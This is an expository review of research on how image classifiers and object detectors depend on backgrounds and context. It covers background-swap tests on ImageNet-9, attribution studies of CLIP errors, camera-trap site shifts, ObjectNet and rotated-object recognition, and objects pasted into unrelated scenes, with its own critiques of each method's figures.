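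## What happens when the object stays and the background changes?

A model that can predict "cow" from a pasture with the cow removed may still not use the pasture when the cow is visible. Keeping the cow and swapping the background tests whether the model uses it.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, the nine-class set from their background-only tests. They used GrabCut to cut out each object along its outline, then pasted it onto the tiled background of another picture. Their three test sets differ only in the source of the background:

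- Mixed-Same: a random picture from the object's own class
- Mixed-Rand: a random picture from a randomly chosen class
- Mixed-Next: a random picture from the next class in a fixed order, so that all objects of one class get backgrounds from the same wrong class

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its gap was 6.0 percentage points.

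Mixed-Same is a better baseline for Mixed-Rand than the untouched photographs are, because Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures share the same editing defects. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the original background, and the tiling makes the scenery look odd. Comparing the two sets cancels much of the effect of these defects. The same network scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, 19.9 points higher than on Mixed-Rand. But it lost 13.9 of those points even on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class, so wrong-class backgrounds cannot explain that part of the drop.

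The subtraction also cancels the effect of some real context. In an ordinary photograph, a dog stands on the lawn, is the right size for it, and is lit from the same side as the lawn. Both mixed sets destroy these relations. A model that relied on them would lose accuracy on both sets, so the gap would not reflect the loss. The gap therefore measures reliance on scenery typical of a class, which is only one part of context.

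The 6.0-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand also slightly understates the effect of mismatched backgrounds. About one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds must come from the object's own class, or the backgrounds would carry information about the label. If the network is as accurate on those pictures as on Mixed-Same, its accuracy on the rest drops by 6.0 × 9/8, or about 6.8 points.

### How large the gaps were

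Xiao and colleagues tested ten convolutional networks, five trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and five on a larger version of ImageNet-9 that includes pictures without bounding boxes.

| Network | Trained on | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | Full ImageNet | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | Full ImageNet | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Full ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
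| Wide ResNet-50x2 | Full ImageNet | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | Full ImageNet | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| AlexNet | Nine classes | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | Nine classes | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | Nine classes | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16-BN | Nine classes | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

The gaps range from 6 to 14 points for the first group and from 13 to 22 for the second. All ten networks did better with the right kind of background, even though the object was fully visible each time.

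A 6-point gap in accuracy can understate how often the background matters, because gains offset losses. If a random background makes a network wrong on ten pictures in a hundred that it had classified correctly, and right on four that it had missed, accuracy falls by 6 points even though the background affected 14 pictures. Accuracy also stays the same when a background weakens the network's support for the right answer but that answer still comes first.

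The gap also combines two effects, the help from a fitting background and the harm from a misleading one. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 84.1% on objects against plain black, compared with 89.9% on Mixed-Same, 75.6% on Mixed-Rand and 71.2% on Mixed-Next. Taken at face value, fitting backgrounds added about 6 points and random ones removed about 8.5. However, plain black is not a truly neutral background, because it is itself unfamiliar.

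### Why did the pretrained networks have smaller gaps?

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but the gap was 6.0 points for the one trained on the full ImageNet and 14.3 points for the one trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference.

One hypothesis was that finer classes force a network to rely on the object. Telling two dog breeds apart requires details of the animal, since the lawn behind them may be the same. The researchers chose 16 ImageNet classes for each of the nine broad categories, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same pictures with labels ranging from 9 classes to 144. The finest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

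The other explanation was the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks on sets ranging from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size. Accuracy rose with more data, but the gap hardly changed. Training on pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, a common way to make networks more robust, did not help either. Only training on Mixed-Rand pictures reduced the gap below that of the pretrained network.

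The full results suggest that the amount of training data may matter more than this implies. The ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-9 scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 20.2 points. Training on the larger version, which has about four times as much data, gave a gap of 14.3 points. The difference is not small, but the larger version also has a different selection of pictures, so size may not be the reason.

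In the table above, the two ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on Mixed-Rand, at 76.3% and 75.6%, and the pretrained Wide ResNet did 5 points worse than its nine-class counterpart. The pretrained networks had smaller gaps mainly because they gained less from matching backgrounds, not because they were more accurate on random ones. The scoring may again be part of the reason, if answers outside the nine headings, such as "fence", count as mistakes. Counting them this way would lower both scores and leave fewer pictures on which the background could change the result. Xiao and colleagues considered the question unresolved and suggested that training on many other classes might also contribute.

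### The worst background for each object

Tests with random backgrounds measure the average effect. Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case. For each object, they searched for a background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects.

This is often called an adversarial test, but the researchers only chose among existing backgrounds and didn't alter any to deceive the network. The 87.5% figure depends heavily on how many backgrounds they could choose from. If all 450 test backgrounds from each of the other eight classes were available, the network had 3,600 chances to misclassify each object. Even if each background had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of fooling the network, independently of the others, it would misclassify about 97% of objects at least once. The 87.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a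 network will fail in use. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes was still right about three times in four.

The most effective insect background caused that ResNet-50 to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, compared with 66.55% for all the insect backgrounds together. Most of the other insect backgrounds had much lower rates. A developer might learn more from finding the few backgrounds that override many different objects than from the headline percentage.

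### How many pictures need their background?

Another widely quoted result is that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. Xiao and colleagues got this figure by comparing a network's answers on three versions of each test picture and sorting the pictures as follows.

| Full photograph | Object on a random background | Background alone | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
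| Right | Wrong | Right | Background required |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Background and object both required |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Background fools the network |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Background and object together fool it |
| Same result as in the next column | Same result as in the previous column | Either | Background irrelevant |

The 35% is the total of the first two rows, for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-9. The background fooled the network in only about 3% of cases.

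This test does not show that the network needed the original background. A network can fail on the second version because it has lost a useful background, because the new background misleads it, or because the cut-out looks strange. The test compares the second version with the untouched photograph, a comparison that the background gap avoids.

This network scored 85.95% on whole photographs and 53.58% on Mixed-Rand. The net loss of 32.4 points is consistent with 35% of images changing from right to wrong and about 3% changing from wrong to right. The network lost 12.2 points even when the new background came from the object's own class, so only about 20 of the 32 points depend on the class of the background. It also had a larger gap than nine of the ten networks in the earlier table, so its 35% should not be taken as typical of image classifiers.

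### Seams, masks and coarse classes

Mixed-Same cancels the effect of rough edges only if they lower accuracy equally in both sets. A fringe of grass left around a dog is hard to see on another lawn but obvious on water, so it would lower accuracy more on the water and make the gap too large. But the fringe is also a clue to the right class, and it would help more on a random background than on a fitting one, making the gap too small. Xiao and colleagues checked the test set by hand and removed cut-outs that kept a lot of background or missed the object, which should limit both effects.

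One test for such artefacts is to replace the background in two different ways. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) does this for image retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for pictures of a given object. It compares natural pictures with versions in which either plain grey or a random COCO scene replaces everything outside the object. It excludes objects whose automatic outline barely overlaps the annotated box, which leaves 1,208 of 1,250. If both replacements have a similar effect, the unnatural look of the grey is unlikely to be the cause, although errors in the outline would affect both.

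Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, left each object in its original picture and added random noise to either the object or its background. Noise on the object disrupted models more on average, but on some pictures noise on the background disrupted highly accurate models much more. This method measures how easily a corrupted region disrupts a model, but not whether the background had suggested a particular class, which a background swap tests.

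With only nine broad classes, many mistakes go uncounted. A network that labels a beetle as an ant is still scored as correct for "insect", and the 116 ImageNet classes under "dog" all count as one. Broad classes also mean that backgrounds in Mixed-Same match their objects less closely, because "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes and a penguin may end up in a forest. For both reasons, a test with finer classes might show larger effects.

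### Does a drop in accuracy mean the model used the background?

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the background. A model may correctly name a water ouzel, a streamside bird, because of the water around it, or mistake a jaguar for a cheetah because of the animal's own pixels. They mainly criticize CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs split into an easy and a hard group by a CLIP model's accuracy. The hard group is supposed to test how models cope with unusual backgrounds.

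To sort errors by cause, they developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). The method starts from the numbers with which a CLIP-type model represents each patch of a picture and groups similar patches into clusters. These tend to follow objects or stretches of scenery. It then hides one cluster at a time, by preventing the model from drawing on those patches at any layer, and records how far the match between the picture and the class description falls. If $s$ is the original match and $s_k$ the match with cluster $k$ hidden, the weight of that cluster is

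$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

The weights form a heatmap for the class the model predicted. A separate program outlines the object, and an error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven depending on how the heatmap overlaps with the object and the background. For foreground-driven errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the wrong class looks like the right one, as a siamang looks like a chimpanzee. If it does, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

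As a check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time. CLIP's accuracy fell faster with their ranking than with those of the other methods they tested. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions matter, but it does not test the rule that assigns each error to the object or the background.

On CounterAnimals, the CLIP model ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. That is about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 extra percentage points of error in the hard group. Many of the other mistakes were confusions between similar classes. The two groups also differ in more than background. Flamingos, for example, tend to appear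 in different poses.

The researchers then built COVAR (Controlled Variants), which changes one factor at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. This produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each by changing the object's size, viewpoint, orientation, position or crop, for a total of 396,000. ViT-B/16's accuracy averaged 23.78 percentage points lower on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

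This result complicates their argument. By CCI's count, background-driven errors were 15.6% of the model's mistakes on the new backgrounds, or about 7.5% of all the pictures. Even if all of these errors were new, they would explain less than a third of the drop. The editing may have altered some objects as well as their surroundings. CCI also probably undercounts background-driven errors, because a heatmap cannot mark evidence that is no longer in the picture. Suppose a model tells water ouzels from similar birds partly by the water. If the bird is now in a kitchen, the model may choose a different small bird based on its feathers. CCI would count this as a fine-grained confusion, although the model would have been right if the water had still been there.

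CCI uses attribution to identify which visible region supports the model's answer, while a background swap tests whether the answer would change in other surroundings. The criticism of accuracy applies strongly to CounterAnimals, which compares different photographs of different animals, and less to ImageNet-9, which places the same cut-out on both backgrounds.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP variants on COVAR. The table shows six of them, and one column converts the share of errors into a share of all pictures. In the model names, the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and B, H and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest.

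| Model and training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | As a share of all pictures | Background-driven share of errors, objects shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% |
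| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14 (378-pixel input), DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |

The clearest finding is that shrinking the object lowered the accuracy of all 18 models and raised the share of their errors driven by the background, roughly doubling it in most cases. A smaller object has fewer pixels to identify it by and more background around it. Changing the viewpoint also caused large drops in accuracy, but the share of background-driven errors rose much less, which supports the argument that accuracy can fall for reasons other than the background.

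Other conclusions in the paper are less secure. Agarwal and colleagues write that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds, but the two OpenAI models in the table show the opposite unless the objects are shrunk. They also credit carefully selected training data, such as DataComp-1B, with reducing this reliance, yet one DataComp model has the highest share of background-driven errors of all 18 models on shrunken objects. These shares can also be misleading because they depend on how many other errors a model makes. The OpenAI ViT-B/32 has a smaller share of background-driven errors than the ViT-H/14 but makes more of them in total.

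Measuring the change in a model's score instead of its accuracy still leaves some ambiguity. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares the same object on two backgrounds while a program gradually reveals both pictures, starting with no information in either. Let $r(t)$ be the difference between the model's two scores at stage $t$, and $d$ the difference at the end. If $d$ is large enough to matter, the method counts $r(t)$ as evidence when it has the same sign as $d$ and as contradiction when it has the opposite sign. If $d$ is negligible, any difference along the way counts as fragility.

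For example, suppose an object's final scores on two backgrounds are 0.8 and 0.5, but its scores halfway through are 0.4 and 0.5. The halfway difference is 0.1 in the opposite direction from the final difference, so it counts as contradiction. Another object's final scores are both 0.8, and its halfway scores are 0.6 and 0.5. Its halfway difference is also 0.1, but this counts as fragility because the background makes no difference to the final scores.

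Lei You tested 72 models on ImageNet-9 and compared cases with nearly the same total response but different behaviour on a separate measurement. The largest of the three components matched the behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The size of the response alone matched it in 35.0%, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Changing how the program reveals the pictures raised the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but left evidence almost unchanged.

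### Following the background through the network

A background gap compares averages over whole test sets, so pictures that the network gets wrong because of a new background are partly offset by pictures that it gets right because of one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead pair each Mixed-Same picture with the Mixed-Rand picture that shows the same cut-out in the same position. They measure how far the network's raw score for its first answer falls when the background changes, which can reveal an effect even if the answer stays the same. They also inspect samples of 100 pairs for seams, halos and damaged objects, and revise the method if more than 5% fail. As a second comparison, they use objects on a plain background, in case the results depend on the replacement scene.

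The pairs serve to trace where in the network the background has its effect. Wang and Lu run the network on both pictures. At one layer, they take the values at the background's positions in the second run, insert them into the first, and let the network finish. They then calculate

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score with the first background, $z(x')$ is the score with the second, and $z_l$ is the score after the exchange at layer $l$. If changing the background in the picture lowers the score from 5 to 3, and the exchange at an early layer lowers it to 3.2, then $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same exchange at a later layer lowers the score only to 4.8, $W_l$ is 0.1, because replacing the values at the background's positions no longer removes most of the background's influence.

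The main results come from two artificial datasets, with ImageNet-9 as an additional check. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto land or water, and UrbanCars has cars pasted into city or country scenes with a second object nearby. In both datasets, the background matched the class in 95% of the training pictures. Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In 86 to 93% of the pairs they kept, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested. This typically began 57 to 66% of the way through the network.

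Part of the vision transformer result follows from its architecture. These models usually take their final answer from a single summary position, so exchanging the patches at the last layer cannot change that answer. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because that network averages over all positions at the end. The percentages cover only pairs in which removing the background or second object had already lowered the score by a set amount, so they do not measure how often models rely on context.

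The study adds to the recombination tests by explaining why the background's influence can be hard to locate. In the later layers, values at the object's positions can carry information from the background, so a heatmap made from those layers may highlight the object even when the background has changed the answer. CCI avoids this problem because it hides the patches from the first layer onwards.

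## How do models cope with real photographs taken in new places or from odd angles?

Real photographs from new places usually differ in lighting, distance and angle as well as background, so the cause of any loss in accuracy is harder to find than with edited pictures.

### Wildlife cameras at familiar and new sites

The main experiment by Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at each site changes little. The researchers chose 20 sites at random in the American Southwest. The 57,868 pictures from these sites either showed animals from 15 classes, such as coyote and bobcat, or were empty.

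The researchers took the Inception-v3 network, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 13,553 pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the sites. The test pictures for familiar sites came from odd-numbered days at those ten sites, and the test pictures for new sites came from nine others. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in plants and animals between the training and test pictures.

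The table shows how often the network's first answer was wrong, with empty pictures left out.

| | Familiar sites | New sites | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 |
| Animals cropped out by their boxes | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 |

The cameras take up to five frames in a row, so a hard picture may come right before or after an easier one. But even when the researchers counted a sequence as correct if the network got any one frame right, the error rate on whole pictures rose from 14.92% to 28.69%.

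The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. But each site had its own mix, so learning backgrounds can help a classifier. If it can recognise a site from the rocks and bushes, it can favour the animals that are common there. At a new site this rule is useless, or misleading if the scenery resembles a familiar site with different animals.

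### What the cropped pictures show

Cropping removes most of the background, and it roughly halved the error at new sites. But it also more than halved the error at familiar sites, where background cues should have helped. This is probably because cropping enlarges the animal. The network takes in a square image only 299 pixels wide, in which a distant coyote may cover just a few pixels. A crop fills that square with the coyote. Because the experiment changed background and size together, the improvement can't be attributed to either one.

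On crops, the error was still 140% higher at new sites than at familiar ones, compared with 115% higher on whole pictures. The scenery outside the box therefore cannot be the whole cause. The rest of the increase could come from the background inside the box, the light, the type of camera (some use infrared and others a white flash), or the animal's distance and pose. In one case, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

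Training on more pictures from the same sites helped only slightly. In a separate test on cropped images, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available pictures per site and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that a much larger number would narrow the gap between new and familiar sites. They estimated that the network needed about 10,000 training examples of a class to do as well at new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

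Detectors performed better in new places. Their mean average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 77 to about 71. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each sequence, the score fell by less than one point, from about 85 to about 84.

### Newer models on the same pictures

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, used the same data to train and test seven models based on CLIP. They first ran a program called MegaDetector to find and crop the animals. All seven models, including the five in this table, were less accurate at new sites.

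| Model | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| WildCLIP | 91.70% | 84.47% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | 88.93% | 82.91% |
| WildIng | 84.10% | 75.80% |
| CLIP Adapter | 79.45% | 69.10% |
| BioCLIP Adapter | 77.09% | 63.45% |

The best of them, WildCLIP, misclassified 8.3% of crops from familiar sites and 15.5% from new ones. The 2018 network had almost the same error at familiar sites but about four percentage points more at new ones. That suggests modest progress, though the two models were tested on different pictures. MegaDetector reduced the new-site test set from 23,275 pictures to 17,114, and the removed pictures may include difficult animals as well as empty frames.

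In the same paper, Santamaria and colleagues also ran the standard CLIP model on these pictures without further training, so none of the sites was more familiar to it than the others. It still scored 39.14% on the "familiar" group and 34.67% on the "new" one. The pictures from the nine new sites therefore seem to be harder, and part of the gap reported since 2018 probably isn't due to novelty. The size of that part is hard to estimate, because a difference of 4.5 points at 39% accuracy doesn't translate directly into a difference at 90%.

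In the paper's test across continents, a CLIP model with an added trainable part scored 84.77% on pictures from the Serengeti after training there, but only 16.17% on the new-site pictures from the United States. This drop is a poor measure of dependence on backgrounds because the species changed too. Standard CLIP scored 34.67% on the same US pictures, so training on African animals had apparently damaged the model's ability to recognise American ones.

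### Household objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to break the usual correlations when the photographs were taken, instead of by editing the images afterwards. They paid 5,982 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, an app specified the object, the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object.

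Workers saw the name of the object but, with two exceptions, no picture of it, so that an example would not influence which chair or teapot they chose. The app showed an animated block turning into the required position, then overlaid it on the phone's camera view. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. The researchers collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. They rejected many photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

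ObjectNet is a test set of 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. Its licence forbids training on it. The researchers tested six ImageNet-trained networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the shared classes. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, named 29% of the ObjectNet objects correctly.

To find the cause, Barbu and colleagues compared the conditions within ObjectNet. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across all classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The same procedure gave a gap of 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. They concluded that these three factors account for much of the drop.

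This method exaggerates the differences because the ranking happens after the results are known. Suppose the network is right 29% of the time on some class in every room. Each shared class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room, so chance alone would put the best room about 15 percentage points ahead of the worst on average. For three camera angles, with about 55 pictures each, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. Chance gaps are smaller for classes that the network nearly always or nearly never recognises, but much of the reported background effect could still be noise. The rotation figure is even harder to interpret, because with 50 rotations each class has only about three pictures per rotation.

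The comparison could also miss an effect of backgrounds. All four settings are rooms in a home, so a network that had learned to associate hammers with workbenches could lose accuracy equally in all of them.

The researchers made a one-time exception to their rule against training on these photographs and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy by 10 points, from 29% to 39%, compared with an average gain of about 37 points on other datasets. With 64 per class, accuracy reached only 50%. The researchers took this as evidence that the varied positions and settings cause the difficulty. The results fit that explanation, but the earlier layers did not change, so the test doesn't show what full retraining could achieve.

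### Cropping ObjectNet to the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had learned from pictures that mostly show one object, while ObjectNet's photographs often show several. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and tested six networks on both the whole photographs and the boxed areas. Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over his own scores for whole photographs, but by only about 10 to 15 points over the original paper's scores. He did not have the original code, and his scores for whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not combine predictions from several altered copies of each photograph.

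Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% on whole photographs to 70.3% on crops. Safety pins were already among the easiest objects to recognize in whole photographs, and most of their pictures show a single pin in someone's hand.

Cropping could help in three ways. It removes scenery that might suggest the wrong class, enlarges the object, as with the wildlife pictures, and removes other objects that the network might label instead. If a banana lies beside a laptop and the network outputs "laptop", the test counts a mistake, although the network may have recognised both. This error comes from giving a picture of several objects a single label, so it is weak evidence that the laptop affected how the network processed the banana.

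Borji calculated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best scores in the original paper, models would still score at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Some of that gap must come from unusual angles, but he also found dim light, objects partly covered by the hands holding them, unusual specimens and some wrong labels. His reanalysis shows that clutter and small objects were a large part of the problem, but he did not test angles separately, so it does not show how much of the rest was due to them.

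An expanded version of the work, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), compared whole images, boxes and objects cut out along their outlines on a range of tasks. Accuracy improved with each tighter region. But in ImageNet-9, objects on plain black were harder to recognise than objects on backgrounds from their own class. Training may explain the difference, because Borji's networks were trained and tested on cut-out objects, whereas the ImageNet-9 network was trained on whole photographs.

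### Has the ObjectNet gap closed?

The largest recent models do far better than the networks of 2019. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores for several CLIP-type models, which were not trained on the labelled ImageNet pictures.

| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder, small (B) | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
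| InternVL-C | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, large (G) | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The two strongest models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the scores are not directly comparable because the models choose from 113 class names on ObjectNet and 1,000 on ImageNet. A fair comparison would use the same 113 names for both, which would probably raise ImageNet accuracy, so a small gap may remain. The gap of 40 points or more has gone, at least for the largest models. Comparable scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find.

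Barbu and colleagues obtained a preliminary human score of about 95% on ObjectNet by asking seven people which objects were present in each scene. As Borji points out, that is a different task from naming one object, so the remaining seven-point gap between people and the best model is not a reliable measure of how far the model lags.

The higher scores do not show that models have stopped using context. The large Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures, which probably include many ordinary kitchens and bathrooms. A model may cope with these rooms because they are now familiar. ObjectNet also cannot isolate the effect of the room because, like CounterAnimals, it compares photographs of different objects.

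### Unusual poses without any background

A computer-generated object can be shown at any angle with no background, so any loss of accuracy must come from the pose. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite several earlier studies, including Alcorn and colleagues (2019), in which networks did much worse on unusual poses. They also draw on Abbas and Deny (2023), who compared 37 networks. The most robust open network in that comparison, a version of EfficientNet, still failed on 14.5% of random poses.

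Ollikka and colleagues compared networks directly with people, which the earlier studies had not done. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, each in 180 random rotations. From these they selected 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and 45 that it had not, and added one upright picture of each object. For every picture, the viewer chose between the right name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had favoured, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

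| | Rotated objects, accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| SWAG, the best of five image-only networks | 70.1% |

On upright objects, four of the five image-only networks made no mistakes and the fifth made one, while people scored 98.0%. GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini did not.

The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks, because EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. On the other half, which EfficientNet had recognised, SWAG scored 82% and people scored close to 100%. Weighting the two halves by EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses gives a rough estimate of 78% for SWAG. That would still be a drop of about 22 points from rotation alone, in a test with only two possible answers.

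The researchers also tested people, showing each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern to interrupt further processing. Twelve people were tested at each duration. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks, a much larger drop than on upright objects. With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average to answer. It therefore seems that people need extra processing after the first glance to recognise a rotated object.

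Similar accuracy does not mean similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance, so if they actually agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. By this measure, even people with very little viewing time made different mistakes from the networks.

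The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. One of them came close to human accuracy, so current models may not share the weakness of the others.

### Separating the cost of viewpoint from the cost of background

The rotated objects give the cleanest estimate of how much an unusual pose lowers accuracy. The best image-only network lost about 18 to 30 points, depending on which pictures are counted. Networks trained on the full ImageNet lost less when backgrounds were swapped, 6 to 14 points, but the tests used different networks, objects and numbers of possible answers. An extreme rotation also isn't obviously equivalent to a randomly chosen background.

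A direct comparison needs the same objects in all four combinations of usual and unusual pose and background. This invented example shows why two separate tests would not be enough:

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pose | 95% | 89% |
| Unusual pose | 80% | 60% |

An unusual background lowers scores by 6 points when the object's pose is usual and by 20 when it is not. An unusual pose lowers them by 15 points on a usual background. Together they lower scores by 35 points, 14 more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction is plausible because a model is likely to rely more on the surroundings when it gets less information from the object, as Agarwal and colleagues found with shrunken objects.

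Researchers could use ObjectNet for a version of this comparison because it records the room, camera angle and rotation requested for each photograph. They would have to decide in advance which room is usual for each object, such as a kitchen for a toaster, instead of ranking the rooms by the network's results. The differences in results between usual and other rooms would then average out to zero if the room had no effect.

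## What happens when an object is pasted into a scene where it does not belong?

Background swaps keep the object and change everything else. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) did the reverse by adding one foreign object to an otherwise unchanged scene. Because they tested object detectors, they could also see how the added object affected detection of the others.

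### Sliding an elephant across a living room

The researchers picked two COCO photographs at random, cut an object out of one along its annotated outline, and pasted it into the other. They moved the object across the second photograph in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it fully inside the frame, and ran the detectors at each position. A typical pair produced about a thousand test pictures. They discarded pairs in which the object was too large to move much or too small to recognise by its own features.

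All five detectors were convolutional models trained on COCO. The paper's title example, which is not one of the random pairs, shows the strongest of them on a living room with an elephant pasted in. Three things went wrong as the elephant moved:

- At several positions, the detector missed the elephant completely.
- At one position, it labelled the elephant a chair.
- Detections of other objects changed, including objects that the elephant did not overlap. A cup and some books disappeared, and a chair became a couch.

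The random pairs gave similar results. When the researchers added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs on a table, the same detector labeled one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut.

### How often do the other objects change?

Rosenfeld and colleagues give no rates for the first two effects. To measure the third, they slid objects across 29 pictures in 5-pixel steps and matched the boxes detected before and after each paste. Boxes could match only if they had the same label. The score for a position is

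$$S = \frac{\text{total overlap of the matched boxes}}{\max(n' - 1,\; n)}$$

$n$ is the number of detections in the original picture, and $n'$ is the number after pasting, minus one for the pasted object. A position counts as affected if $S$ is below a threshold. The table shows the percentage of affected positions at three thresholds.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 75.6% |
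| All, ignoring changes of label | 6.6% | 15.9% | 75.5% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers none of them | 2.4% | 4.5% | 22.4% |

At a threshold of 0.99, a box that moves by a few pixels can count as a change, so the middle column is more informative. There, the rate drops from 20.6% to 4.5% when the pasted object covers none of the detected objects, so occlusion accounts for much of the effect. The coverage test uses whole boxes, which means every pixel of the detected objects was still visible in the remaining 4.5%, and those changes must have another cause.

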